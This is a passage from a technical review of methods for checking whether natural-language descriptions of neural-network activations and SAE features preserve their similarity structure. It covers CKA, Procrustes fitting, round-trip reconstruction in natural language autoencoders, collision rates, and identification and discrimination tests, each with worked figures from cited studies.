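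The overlap depends on k. In the five-item example, it is 0.80 for one neighbour, 1 for two and 0.87 for three. It is always 1 for four, because both lists contain every other item. At k = 1, the only mismatch is for E, whose vector is slightly closer to B's but whose description is slightly closer to A's. Exchanging the descriptions of A and B would remove that mismatch and raise the overlap to 1, so a mistake can raise this measure too. Randomly assigned descriptions have an expected overlap of k/(n − 1), which for 100 items is 0.10 with ten neighbours and 0.51 with fifty. A single overlap figure means little without k and the chance level, and it is safer to report the overlap for several values of k.

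Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares tables of similarities. The researcher subtracts the mean from each set of vectors and computes the dot product of every pair of items, which gives a table K for the representations and a table L for the encoded descriptions. Then

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

CKA is the cosine between the two tables, each treated as one long vector. The largest dot products dominate the sums, so CKA mainly measures whether the descriptions preserve the directions in which the representations vary most, and it is poor at detecting a loss of fine detail. In the five-item example, with one minus the distance as the similarity and the tables centred, CKA is 0.986 both before and after swapping A and B.

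CKA can also be high for unrelated vectors, because it includes the diagonal of each similarity table, where each item is compared with itself. Random vectors with many entries are nearly at right angles to one another, so the diagonal values are much larger than the rest in both tables. For 100 items with random activations of 4,096 entries and unrelated random text vectors of 768 entries, CKA is about 0.93, while the structure correlation is near 0. The effect is weaker for real vectors, which vary mostly along fewer directions. Still, a researcher with few items should use a version of CKA that corrects for this bias, or compare the result with the CKA of shuffled descriptions.

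Procrustes fitting rotates or reflects one set of vectors until it lies as close as possible to the other, and then measures the gaps that remain. Let the rows of X and Y hold the two sets of centred vectors, scaled so that the squared entries of each table add up to 1. If one set has shorter vectors, zeros make up the difference. The smallest possible sum of squared gaps is

2 − 2(s₁ + s₂ + …)

where s₁, s₂ and so on are the singular values of XᵀY. They measure how strongly the two sets vary together along matched directions. A perfect fit leaves a sum of 0.

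The main advantage is that every item has its own gap, so a researcher can see which descriptions are out of place. Muttenthaler and colleagues call this kind of step "bridging" because it brings two sets of representations into a shared space where they can be compared directly. The step also has uses beyond scoring. Training word vectors twice on the same texts produces spaces with different orientations, so Rettenmeier (2020) aligned such spaces in *Word Embeddings* before averaging them to get more stable vectors.

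A rotation in hundreds of dimensions has so many adjustable parameters that it can bring even 100 unrelated pairs of vectors close together. The researcher should therefore fit the rotation on some items and measure the gaps between paired vectors on others. If there are fewer items than vector entries, the researcher should first reduce both sets of vectors to fewer dimensions.

For most describers, a sensible minimum seems to be the structure correlation plus nearest-neighbour overlap at a few values of k, since the correlation depends mostly on distant pairs and the overlap only on close ones. Procrustes fitting is worth the extra work when the aim is to find the faulty descriptions. CKA adds the least, because it detects the same coarse agreement that inflates the structure correlation.

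### Evidence from SAE features

Few studies appear to have correlated the two sets of distances directly. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (October 2026) did so for 95,206 pairs of features from 136 SAEs, about 700 pairs per SAE, and found a median correlation of about 0.43 within an SAE. The SAEs cover five families of language models and seven architectures. Pooling all the pairs gives 0.42, so differences between SAEs don't explain the result. The labeller saw eight tokens of text around each feature's strongest activation, and windows of 16, 32 and 64 tokens gave much the same trend.

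*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* reports a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰ for the pooled correlation but no test that shuffles the labels among features. That p-value deserves little weight because so many of the pairs overlap. The consistency across SAEs is better evidence. Of the 136 correlations, 130 were positive, whereas about half would be expected to be positive if labels were unrelated to decoder directions. SAEs trained on the same model are not fully independent, but that could hardly explain so many positive correlations. The analysis used only pairs with "sufficiently distinct decoder directions", so the correlations do not describe all pairs of features.

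The study treated the labels as a guide to meaning and used the correlation to justify decoder similarity as a measure of redundancy among features, not to test the labels. Someone who wants to evaluate the labels has to assume instead that decoder directions are the standard the labels should meet, because one correlation can't validate both the labels and decoder similarity.

Some of the shortfall from 1 arises because features with similar decoder vectors can be active on different tokens. The study describes two features of an SAE for Pythia-160M whose decoder vectors have a cosine of 0.74. One is active on the word "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose". In a test corpus, the first was active on 316 tokens and the second on 57, with only 7 in common. As in the earlier example of mildly and very formal passages, accurate labels for these features should differ. In an average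 SAE, 21.5% of the feature pairs with closely aligned decoder vectors were active at largely separate positions. A correlation of 0.43 therefore shows that labels preserve part of the decoder structure, but not how much a perfect labeller would preserve.

### Evidence from writing styles and image captions

In *Latent Space Interpretation for Stylistic Analysis and Explainable Authorship Attribution*, Alshomary, Ri and colleagues (2024) studied a model that places documents by the same author close together. They had a language model describe the style of each document, then condensed the descriptions into 1,470 features such as "passive voice". For each author, they computed an average embedding, a distribution over the style features and a distribution over topics. The distances between authors' embeddings correlated fairly strongly with the distances between their topic distributions,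 and more strongly with the distances between their style distributions.

This result is indirect evidence that style descriptions can follow the structure of an embedding space. Alshomary and colleagues compared how often features occurred, not how similar the descriptions were as texts. The language model also wrote its descriptions from the documents, without seeing the embeddings. Topic and style both correlated with the embeddings, and authors who share a topic may also share a style, so it is hard to know how much of the correlation is due to style alone.

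To get their headline correlation of 0.79, they grouped similar authors into clusters, represented each document by its similarity to the cluster centres, and checked whether pairs of documents that were similar in the original space were still similar in the new one. Using random points instead of cluster centres gave lower correlations of 0.31 and 0.38. The calculation never uses the style descriptions attached to the clusters, so the 0.79 doesn't measure how well those descriptions preserve similarity and would be the same if they were nonsense.

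Image captions provide a cleaner comparison, though with human judgments instead of a model's vectors. In *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* (Simkova, Doerig and colleagues, 2025), 63 people arranged 100 photographs on a screen so that similar ones were close together. In a separate session, they arranged 100 one-sentence captions of those photographs. Averaged over all participants, the distances between photographs and the distances between their captions had a Spearman correlation of 0.781. One-sentence captions can evidently preserve much of the similarity structure that people see in varied scenes.

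The correlation between one person's arrangement of the photographs and one person's arrangement of the captions averaged 0.161. Averaging 63 tables of distances cancels much of the individual variation, so a structure correlation from averaged distances is not comparable with one from single measurements (a later section explains how to correct for noise). Simkova and colleagues also considered whether people remembered the photographs when they arranged the captions. The two structures still overlapped when the analysis included only first sessions, in which each person had seen one kind of material. However, the photographs came from a set chosen for its variety, which makes agreement easier than it would be among similar scenes.

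Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues, in *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception*, replaced the human judges of captions with text encoders. They encoded one human caption and five machine-written ones for each of 100 photographs with five language models, then compared the distances between the encodings with how people had arranged the photographs. They tested each correlation with 1,000 permutations. The human captions gave a correlation of about 0.21 with the text encoder Qwen3 Embedding, and significantly lower ones with BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1, none of which is specifically trained to compare the meanings of texts. The machine-written captions gave higher correlations than the human ones.

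In a comparison with brain scans from the same people, the human captions beat most of the machine-written ones in areas that respond to places with Qwen3 Embedding as the encoder, but were among the worst with other encoders. The choice of encoder can therefore change which describer appears better, so a ranking of describers is more convincing if it holds for several encoders.

Bavaresco and colleagues also reported, for each person, the encoder layer with the highest correlation. Picking the best of many layers raises the score somewhat even if all the layers are equally good. A researcher who does this with descriptions should choose the layer using separate items, or repeat the choice in every shuffle of the Mantel test so that the shuffled scores are raised in the same way.

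### High scores from unlike systems

Dujmović and colleagues argue that two systems can have matching distances even though they respond to entirely different properties of their inputs. Their simplest demonstration uses points on a plane. One system's distances depend on how far apart two points are, and the other's on the angle between them as seen from the origin. If the points form clusters around (1, 8) and (8, 1), points in different clusters are far apart and at a wide angle, so the two systems agree closely. If the same systems are compared on clusters around (1, 1) and (8, 8), points in different clusters are still far apart but lie in the same direction from the origin, and the agreement largely disappears.

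They then showed that this can happen in realistic networks. They trained one image classifier on ordinary photographs and another on copies in which a single added pixel indicated the category. The second network classified marked photographs perfectly and unmarked ones at about chance, so it had learned to rely on the pixel. When categories that the ordinary network represented similarly had their pixels close together, the structure correlation between the two networks was about as high as between two ordinary networks. The correlation was much lower with the pixels in unrelated positions.

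The same manipulation worked with brain recordings. A network that relied on small patches, placed to match the distances between categories in a macaque's visual cortex, correlated with the macaque's responses as strongly as an ordinary network did.

Dujmović and colleagues anticipated the objection that a match with brain data would hardly happen by accident, since they had built it into the images. In their last experiment, they placed the pixels without looking at any brain data, following only the natural hierarchy of the categories, with animate things near one another, faces near other faces and so on. The network trained on these images matched human brain responses as well as a network trained on ordinary photographs. Real properties such as colour, texture and shape may well follow the same hierarchy, so accidental matches are plausible.

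Another reply relies on the philosophical view that a representation consists entirely in its relations to other representations. On that view, matching distances are enough for two systems to represent things alike. Dujmović and colleagues accept that this follows, but point out that the match can still vary with the choice of stimuli. The reply is even weaker for descriptions, because a reader wants to know what two items have in common, which distances alone don't show.

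Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen defend the method on more practical grounds. A distance table omits how a system spreads information over its neurons, which is useful if later stages of processing depend only on the distances. Dujmović and colleagues agree, but object that the table also omits which properties of the stimuli produced the distances. They criticize the conclusions people draw from the method, not the method itself, and they don't claim that confounds explain any particular published result.

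The criticism applies to descriptions too. Suppose the activations encode only how formal a passage is, while the descriptions give only its topic. In a sample of contracts, medical papers, football chat and jokes, topic and formality go together, so the structure correlation may be high. Adding chatty messages about contracts and scholarly articles about football would make formality less dependent on topic and lower the correlation. Dujmović and colleagues recommend controlled tests of this kind, along with more varied datasets.

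They also suggest building a distance table from an explicit hypothesis. Here, the researcher could rate each passage for formality, compute the differences between ratings, and correlate them with both existing tables. A strong correlation with the activations and a weak one with the descriptions would reveal the mismatch. This only works for properties someone has thought of. The input text as a whole is a broader confound that needs its own controls.

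### Whether structure helps with new items

Research on topographic similarity gives mixed support to the idea that descriptions with a high structure correlation also work well for items outside the sample. In the game studied by Rita and colleagues, a speaker network sends a message about an object and a listener network has to rebuild the object from it, much as an NLA's reconstructor rebuilds an activation from a description. Each object has six attributes with ten possible values each, which makes a million possible objects, and the networks trained on 4,000 of them. Rita and colleagues measured generalisation by training a fresh listener on the speaker's messages and testing it on new objects.

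With standard training, the speaker soon gave different objects different messages, even for objects it had not seen in training. But topographic similarity was only 0.22, and the fresh listener scored 0.58 out of 1 on new objects. Messages can therefore distinguish objects well without similar objects getting similar messages. Rita and colleagues traced the problem to the original listener, which overfitted to the training objects and so guided the speaker poorly. When they restarted the listener after every update of the speaker and stopped its training before it overfitted, topographic similarity rose to 0.39 and the fresh listener's score rose to 0.95.

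By contrast, topographic similarity did not correlate with generalisation in a 2020 experiment by Chaabouni and colleagues. Rita and colleagues suggest that standard training produces too narrow a range of scores for a relationship to show up. Their results make this plausible, since the correlation became strong once they varied how long the listener trained.

Other experiments used photographs instead of lists of attributes. On a collection of celebrity faces, with 1% of the training data, better control of the listener raised generalisation from 0.39 to 0.69. Across the photograph experiments, however, gains in generalisation again did not go together with gains in topographic similarity. One possible reason is that the right distance between two lists of attributes is obvious, while the distance between two photographs depends on how someone chooses to measure it. Activations are more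 like photographs in this respect, so a researcher who needs descriptions to work on new items should test them on new items rather than rely on the structure correlation.

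## Testing each description against its own representation

A structure correlation can stay high even when a describer swaps the descriptions of two neighbours or gets every item systematically wrong, so researchers have to test consistency item by item. They usually do this with a round trip, in which the describer turns a vector into text, a second model turns the text back into a vector, and the researchers measure its distance from the original.

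### Re-encoding the description

Tennenholtz and colleagues introduced this test for their film describer in 2023, under the name semantic consistency. For a description o written from a vector w,

SC(o, w) = d(P(o), w)

where P turns a text into a vector in the same space as w, and d is a distance or a similarity. They used cosine similarity, so higher scores are better.

They made each film's embedding by joining its plot descriptions and reviews, passing the text through an encoder and averaging the output vectors. The describer, a small version of Google's language model PaLM 2, learned 24 tasks, such as summarising the plot, writing a negative review, pitching the film to a producer or comparing two films. For the test, they used 1,000 examples that the describer had not seen in training, and re-encoded its texts with the encoder that had produced the embeddings. They also asked 100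 people to rate 40 texts per task for agreement with the plot, coherence and quality, on a scale that they converted to run from 0 to 1. These are five of the 24 results:

| Task | Semantic consistency (cosine) | Behavioural consistency (rank correlation) | Raters: agrees with plot | Raters: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch the film to a producer | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Summarise the plot | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
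| List similarities and differences of two films | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Explain why a fan of one film would like another | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| List what two neighbouring films have in common | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.91 | 0.93 |

Across the 24 tasks, the correlation between the cosine and the rated agreement with the plot is only about 0.34. The cosines all lie between 0.77 and 0.96, and 21 of them are at least 0.86, so on their own they suggest that the describer does nearly everything well. But the raters thought poorly of the lists of similarities and differences, which they also gave only 0.40 for coherence, and they liked the texts with the lowest cosine.

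Some of this mismatch is harmless. The formula takes only one source vector, but a comparison concerns two films. A good list of what the films have in common leaves out everything peculiar to either, so its vector should lie some distance from both. This explains why a good text can have a low cosine, but not why texts that people found inaccurate and incoherent scored 0.86.

One advantage of the round trip over human ratings is that it needs no reference text. Tennenholtz and colleagues used it on points between *Forrest Gump* and other films, where no film exists and a rater would have nothing to check the description against. Scores tended to be lower for points further from the real films, as one would expect from a describer trained only on real films.

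### A floor from mismatched pairs

A cosine of 0.86 is hard to interpret without the score for a description of a different film. Texts about films share a subject and much of their vocabulary, and this alone can make their vectors similar, as it did for the papers on transportation research.

The remedy is to pair each vector with the description of a different item, chosen at random, and take the average cosine as a floor. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, rescales the score accordingly:

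rescaled score = (cosine − floor) / (1 − floor)

The rescaled score is 0 for descriptions that fit no better than mismatched ones and 1 for a perfect round trip. The film results don't include a floor. If the floor were 0.80, the pitches would have a rescaled score of 0.80, the lists of similarities and differences 0.30, and the lists of common features −0.15. If it were 0.50, the same three scores would be 0.92, 0.72 and 0.54. The raw cosines are consistent with either floor, so they can't show whether the describer did well on the lists of similarities and differences.

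The floor should come from descriptions of the same kind, because a list of five flaws and a plot summary may differ in how close they lie to film embeddings in general. Random pairs also set a low floor, which a description that gave only the genre would easily exceed. A second floor, computed by pairing descriptions with other films of the same genre, is therefore useful.

### One encoder on both sides

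The same encoder made the film embeddings and re-encoded the descriptions, so the round trip misses any error that barely changes the encoder's output. Suppose the encoder gives almost the same vector to a film set in 1912 and an otherwise identical film set in 1952. The embedding then contains almost no information about the date, so the describer has to guess, and a wrong guess barely changes the re-encoded vector. The high score correctly measures how well the text matches the vector, but the text may still be wrong about the film.

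A different problem arises when the describer trains on the round-trip score itself, as an NLA does. The describer can then learn wording that works only with the reconstructor it trained with. Dingeto tested for this with small NLAs trained on the activations of a model that read stories and marketplace scenes generated from templates, so the true content of every activation was known. Replacing the original reconstructor with one that had never seen the describer's output lowered the rescaled score by 0.17 to 0.38. The new reconstructor still responded to the true claims but failed to use false wording that the original had come to depend on, so the drop wasn't simply due to a worse reconstructor.

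This was an artificial setting, and Denamganaï found a private convention in only one of two released NLAs. Still, the possibility of such a convention is a reason to train a second, independent reconstructor where the budget allows. A cheaper check for films is to encode both the description and the film's original plot and reviews with an unrelated encoder, then see whether the two texts remain close.

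### Predicting behaviour from the text

Tennenholtz and colleagues call their ranking test for user embeddings behavioural consistency. For a profile o written from the embedding of user u,

BC(o, u) = RankingScore(Rᵤ, ρ(o))

Here ρ(o) is the order in which a program ranks a set of films given only the text o, and Rᵤ is the order given by the user's real ratings. The ranking score can be Spearman's correlation or any other measure of how well two orders agree. For film descriptions, the program instead ranks users by how well the film should suit them. In both cases, the program was the same text encoder used for the other score, ranking by similarity to the description, so the two scores aren't independent.

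How missing ratings are treated also affects what the score measures. For user profiles, Tennenholtz and colleagues selected films at random and counted a film as zero stars if the user hadn't rated it. With 62,423 films and 162,541 users, MovieLens has only about one rating for every 400 possible user-film pairs. Most of the randomly selected films would therefore count as zero, and a ranking program could do well by predicting which films a person has rated, regardless of what the person thought of them.

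On the task of explaining why a fan of one film would like another, semantic consistency was 0.83 but behavioural consistency was only 0.48. The two scores can differ because they depend on different parts of a text. If a description tells a film's whole plot but omits that it is a cartoon for small children, the re-encoded vector may hardly change, while the predicted audience changes completely. A text that says only that the film was a huge hit would predict many ratings but re-encode badly.

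The cause of the 0.48 is unclear. Tennenholtz and colleagues say in one place that this task used nearest neighbours and in another that it used random pairs, and their example matches a comedian's show with an action film about revenge. A text about two such different films might well fail to predict the audience of either. But the lists of similarities and differences also described random pairs and reached 0.83.

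A low behavioural score can have causes other than a poor description. The film embeddings came from plots and reviews, so they may lack the information that determines the ratings, and the ranking program may make poor use of the text it is given. Giving the program a reference text instead of the description shows the best achievable score. Tennenholtz and colleagues did this for user profiles and also included a random ranking as a floor.

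The score can also rise for reasons unrelated to the descriptions. When researchers shifted user embeddings towards a stronger taste for something such as funny films, behavioural consistency went up. They suspect this is because people with extreme tastes are easier to predict.

### Reconstruction in natural language autoencoders

In an NLA, the reconstructor completes the round trip. The loss that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues minimise is the average squared distance between an activation h and AR(z), its reconstruction from the description z:

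L = E |h − AR(z)|²

They report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − L / E |h − m|²

where m is the average activation. After the first training stage, on summaries, FVE is about 0.3 to 0.4. It then grows roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, and their finished NLAs reach 0.6 to 0.8. For Google's Gemma-3-27B, the climb from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on sixteen high-end graphics processors. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, repeated the training on three smaller open models and reached about 0.75.

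Because the activations have length one, FVE is a rescaled cosine. If the reconstructions also have length one and their average cosine with the activations is c, then L = 2(1 − c). The variance in the denominator is 1 − |m|², so

FVE = 1 − 2(1 − c) / (1 − |m|²)

If the average activation has length 0.8, an FVE of 0.35 corresponds to a cosine of 0.883, and an FVE of 0.75 to a cosine of 0.955. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always returned the average direction would still have a cosine of 0.80, but its FVE would be slightly below 0. FVE therefore has a built-in baseline for ignoring the text, which the raw cosine used in the film study lacks.

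The built-in floor doesn't make FVE comparable between models. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* applied released NLAs, without retraining them, to copies of their models fine-tuned to conceal a secret word. It kept the variance in the denominator fixed at the original model's value. The average FVE rose by about 0.1 for Qwen2.5-7B, but for Llama-3.3-70B it fell by 0.31 on prompts about the secret word and by 0.08 on neutral ones. FVE therefore depends on the particular set of activations as well as the describer.

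### What a high average leaves out

Good reconstruction does preserve part of the similarity structure. Let eᵢ be the straight-line distance between activation i and its reconstruction. By the triangle inequality, the distance between two reconstructions differs from the distance between the two activations by at most eᵢ + eⱼ. In the example with an FVE of 0.75, a typical error is 0.3 and two unrelated activations are typically 0.85 apart. If both have typical errors, their reconstructions are at least 0.25 apart, so their descriptions can't be the same. For two neighbours only 0.3 apart, the same errors don't rule out identical descriptions.

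Losing a small difference between activations may barely lower FVE, as an invented example with four activations shows. A and B lie on a circle of radius one at 5° and −5°, and C and D lie at 175° and 185°. Their average is zero, so the variance is 1. The describer writes one text for both A and B and another for both C and D, and the reconstructor returns the points at 0° and 180°. Each squared error is 2(1 − cos 5°), or 0.0076, which gives an FVE of 0.992. The distances from A and B to C and D were 1.99 or 2 and are now exactly 2. The distance between A and B was 0.17 and is now 0, because they share the same text.

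At realistic scores, the lost part can be much larger. If three quarters of the variance in a set of activations lies between topics and one quarter within them, descriptions that only name the topic can reach an FVE of about 0.75, which is as high as many trained NLAs get. Real NLA descriptions contain more than topics, but FVE alone can't distinguish them from topic-only descriptions, so how well they tell neighbours apart needs a separate test.

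Dingeto's audit of a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B suggests that reconstruction depends mostly on the general drift of a text. The NLA had a rescaled score of 0.84. Dingeto then changed one specific claim at a time to a false alternative and reran the reconstructor. Only about 2% of the 1,517 changes lowered the score by more than 0.05. Rewording the descriptions also made little difference, but hiding their content words ruined the reconstruction. The 2% is a lower bound, because a control test had only a 28% detection rate for a topic known to be present. Dingeto also found that many of the specific facts were hard to recover from the activations themselves. In those cases, the describer has invented a detail, and the vectors contained no corresponding difference for the description to preserve.

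Lek and colleagues identify another kind of information that the reconstruction score can miss. Given a description z, the best a reconstructor can do is point towards the average of all activations that z might describe. The smallest possible expected loss is then

2 − 2|μ(z)|

where μ(z) is that average. In their example, an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). With no description, the average is zero and the loss is 2. A description that says "horizontal" rules out half of the candidates, but the remaining two are opposite, so their average is still zero and the loss is still 2. By the same formula, a description that narrowed the choice to (1, 0) and (0, 1) would bring the loss down to 0.59, although it too leaves two candidates.

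This bias is partly useful for studying similarity structure, because it makes an NLA more likely to give the same description to vectors that lie fairly close together than to vectors that point in opposite directions. However, training doesn't reward the describer for reporting a property that opposite vectors share. Lek and colleagues propose a different reward, in which the reconstructor uses the text to clean up a noisy copy of the activation. The word "horizontal" then helps, because it rules out vertical candidates that are consistent with the noisy copy.

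More training doesn't reliably fix these gaps. Bazzani and Mossing followed twelve training runs and found that every evaluation improved during the first 100 rounds. After that, the descriptions became less useful for dating old books and named a plausible method for a maths problem less often, even though the reconstruction reward kept rising. They suggest that the descriptions dropped details that did little for reconstruction in favour of ones that helped more, and point out that copying the input text would also reconstruct well. The checkpoint with the highest FVE may therefore not have the most informative descriptions. A high FVE also doesn't rule out the swapped words of Denamganaï's proof.

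### Agreement within a cluster

Researchers also use "consistency" for agreement among several texts, which is a different property. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, applies "semantic consistency" to answers that keep their meaning when someone rewords the prompt, which is closer to stability. For descriptions, the useful version concerns items whose vectors form a tight cluster. If t₁ to tₘ are the encoded descriptions of the m items in a cluster, their agreement is the average cosine over all pairs:

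agreement = 2 / (m(m − 1)) × Σ cos(tᵢ, tⱼ), summed over all pairs with i < j

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) uses this formula to check whether the tokens most strongly linked to an SAE feature belong together. The formula also suits feature labels, which usually come without a reconstructor to turn them back into vectors. The clusters have to come from the vectors, because if a researcher groups items by their descriptions, the agreement will be high whatever the vectors are like.

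A common variant compares each text with the centre of the group. *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for repeated answers to one prompt. The two versions give different numbers for the same texts. For encoded texts of length one, let s be the average cosine with the centre. Then

agreement = (m s² − 1) / (m − 1)

If the vectors for five texts are at right angles to one another, their agreement is 0, but s is 0.45 because each text helps determine the centre it is compared with. If five texts have an agreement of 0.5, s is 0.77. Values of s from groups of different sizes shouldn't be compared without correcting for group size.

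Agreement also needs a baseline, because identical descriptions agree perfectly even when they are shuffled between clusters. The researcher should therefore subtract the average cosine between descriptions from different clusters. An agreement of 0.80 is impressive if that average is 0.40 and nearly worthless if it is 0.78. Shared formatting can raise both figures, so *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* removed the recurring field names from its structured answers and encoded the answers again. The effect under study was just as large without the field names.

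Descriptions can also be similar because they share the same mistake. Tennenholtz and colleagues repeated their film study with Amazon products, and one of the rating forms they reproduce is for a women's watch with a leopard-pattern strap. Both descriptions on the form are of a man's wallet, so they would closely match each other even though neither describes the watch.

Agreement can still help a reader decide which claims to take seriously. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran an NLA on the last ten tokens of each text in a set and counted how often each claim about the final token also appeared at the earlier ones. Recurring claims were more likely to be true. But neighbouring tokens share most of their context, so the describer may also repeat errors, and recurrence is better for ranking claims than for proving any one of them.

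## Testing whether different representations get different descriptions

A vague description can pass a consistency test. For example, "the model is processing text" is true of every activation, so testing it against any one of them finds no error. Differentiation tests detect this weakness by checking whether the same description would fit other activations equally well.

Denamganaï defines the informativeness of a description as −log μ, where μ is the share of activations it is true of. In base 2, a description true of every activation carries 0 bits, one true of half of them carries 1 bit, and one true of one in a thousand carries about 10 bits. Bits from independent claims add up. Estimating μ directly would mean checking each description against thousands of activations, so practical tests use a limited set of alternatives. These tests get harder as the alternatives get closer to the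 truth.

### Collisions between distant vectors

The easiest test looks for collisions, which are pairs of distant vectors with nearly the same description. *SAEExplainer* counts them among SAE features with a score called the Feature Semantic Similarity Rate:

1. For every pair of features, compute the cosine similarity of the two decoder vectors and that of the two encoded labels.
2. Take the tenth of pairs with the lowest decoder similarity. These are the distant pairs.
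3. Find the label similarity that only a tenth of all pairs reach.
4. Report the percentage of distant pairs that reach it.

If labels were unrelated to decoder vectors, 10% of the distant pairs would be in the top tenth for label similarity. A describer has to score below 10% to show that its labels distinguish distant features.

*SAEExplainer* applied the score to 2,000 features from layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, which form 1,999,000 pairs, 199,900 of them distant. It compared its own describer with two sets of labels from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes explanations of SAE features:

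| Source of the labels | Collision rate | Average similarity of distant labels |
|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia's default (GPT-4o-mini) | 15.92% | 0.475 |
| Neuronpedia with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.66% | 0.406 |
| The describer from *SAEExplainer* | 3.74% | 0.383 |

The default labels are often broad. For example, they describe two distant features as "Technical terms related to web development and design" and "Technical terms related to databases and software development". The new describer names HTML and CSS styling for the first and database migration code for the second. Its training favours such detail. For each feature, it wrote six candidate labels, and another language model wrote four texts to fit each one. The candidate whose texts activated the feature most strongly became the preferred example. The describer also had an advantage in this comparison because it reads the decoder vector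 itself, while the usual method uses example passages.

Randomly reassigning the default labels among the 2,000 features would lower the expected collision rate from 15.92% to 10%, even though nearly every label would then be wrong. Labels that are distinct but unrelated to their features can therefore score better than the real ones on this measure. A consistent code, such as one that swaps the names of whole topics, could score better still, because it can give dissimilar features different labels even when every label is false.

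Part of the excess over 10% may come from the definition of distance. The lowest cosines include vectors that point in opposite directions, and opposite ends of one scale, such as formal and informal, should get similar labels. Most of the other pairs counted as distant may be barely distant. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the size of Llama's activations, a tenth of cosines between random directions fall below about −0.02. Real features aren't random directions, but reporting the cosines alongside the rate would make it easier to interpret.

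A low collision rate doesn't rule out vague labels either. Suppose 2,000 features fall into eight topics of 250, and a describer labels each feature with only the name of its topic. About 12.5% of all pairs then have identical labels, so the top tenth of pairs by label similarity contains only identical labels. If no distant pair shares a topic, the collision rate is a perfect 0%, even though the describer uses only eight labels. The average similarity of distant labels wouldn't reveal the problem either, because features from different topics get different labels. Detecting it requires a test that includes alternatives from the same topic.

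### Identification among random alternatives

In an identification test, a reader receives one description and several candidate sources, and has to pick the source it belongs to. The result depends heavily on the number of candidates. Let p be the probability that a randomly chosen alternative fits the description at least as well as the true source. With K independent alternatives, the true source comes first with probability

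(1 − p)^K

If p is 1%, the reader succeeds 92% of the time against eight alternatives, 37% against 100 and almost never against 999. Actual success rates fall more slowly as alternatives are added, because real descriptions vary in quality, but a success rate is still hard to interpret without the number of alternatives.

Denamganaï cites an experiment by Sviatoslav Chalnev in which descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. The formula implies that only about one random activation in 23,000 would fit a description as well as its source did. Chalnev took the result mostly as a sign that the round trip worked, not that the descriptions were good. Linear probes, simple classifiers trained directly on activations, classified the same activations better.

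To compare tests with different numbers of alternatives, a researcher can report the share of alternatives that rank below the true source, counting a tie as half. Random guessing averages 0.5 on this measure for any number of alternatives, whereas its chance of picking the true source is 1/(K + 1) when there are K alternatives.

No such adjustment exists for how similar the alternatives are to the source. Suppose one film in twenty is a horror film and a description says only "a horror film". Against eight random films, the description singles out its source 66% of the time, and the source ranks above 97.5% of the alternatives, counting ties as half. Against eight other horror films, the reader can only guess, and is right one time in nine. Random alternatives test only coarse distinctions, so a researcher has to choose alternatives that differ from the source in ways that matter to the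 eventual reader.

### Discrimination among close alternatives

In a discrimination test, a reader picks the true account of an item from among false ones that closely resemble it. Denamganaï ran both kinds of test on the released NLAs for the language models Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. The items were real chatbot conversations, 96 for Qwen and 93 for Gemma, and the NLA described one activation near the end of each conversation.

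A language model read each conversation and wrote short accounts of its topic, its genre or purpose, what the user did and what the assistant did. It then wrote up to eight fluent alternatives to each account, each with one or two claims changed. For example, one alternative changed the user's "reality-shifting" adventure to a "time-traveling" one. The identification test instead used the true accounts of eight other conversations as alternatives.

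Each rival had to pass two checks that it was false. Its new content words could not occur in the conversation, and a language-model judge had to choose the true account over it in both presentation orders. Both orders were needed because the judge tended to choose whichever account came first. Given two true accounts, it chose the same one in both orders only 28% of the time.

Readers then ranked the accounts based on the NLA description, the activation or the conversation itself. One reader was DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a large language model. Another used the NLA's reconstructor to turn each account into a vector and compared that vector with the activation or with the vector rebuilt from the description.

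### The shuffled-evidence floor

The wording of a lineup can reveal the true account, because each rival is an edited copy of it and editing may leave traces, such as a slightly forced phrase. Denamganaï measured this by running every reader again on the same lineups with evidence from a different conversation. That evidence has no bearing on the accounts, so any success comes from the lineup alone. The score on these runs is called the shuffled-evidence floor. The formula that rescaled round-trip cosines against mismatched pairs then converts each score into a gain over this floor, which is 0% if the right evidence adds nothing and 100% if it leads to a perfect ranking.

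For Qwen, the large language model scored 0.615 with the right NLA description and 0.563 with a description of another conversation, a gain of 12%. In a full lineup of nine accounts, these scores correspond to picking the true account about 32% and 22% of the time. Random guessing would be right 11% of the time, so half of the 22% comes from clues in the lineup.

Raw scores can be very misleading here. Gemma's reconstructor, applied to Qwen's descriptions and to reworded true accounts, scored 0.721, the best result of any reader without access to the conversation. But its floor was already 0.699, because the rewording had made the true account stand out from the alternatives. The descriptions added only 0.022.

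### Results for the two models

These are the main results for Qwen. The identification column gives the share of alternatives beaten, and the other two give gains over the floor.

| Reader and evidence | Identification | Gain against close rivals | Gain with the true account reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, conversation | 0.970 | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| Language model, NLA description | 0.857 | 12.0% | 12.5% |
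| Reconstructor, NLA description | 0.786 | 17.8% | 2.0% |
| Reconstructor, activation | 0.799 | 17.7% | 2.4% |
| Linear probe, activation | 0.857 | 17.3% | 4.9% |

Readers given the description or the activation gained 58 to 74% on identification but only about 18% or less against close rivals. One small model, trained to judge whether one text implies another, failed even at identification when it read the descriptions. When it read the conversations instead, it gained 62.9% against close rivals, so the distinguishing details were not hard to find there.

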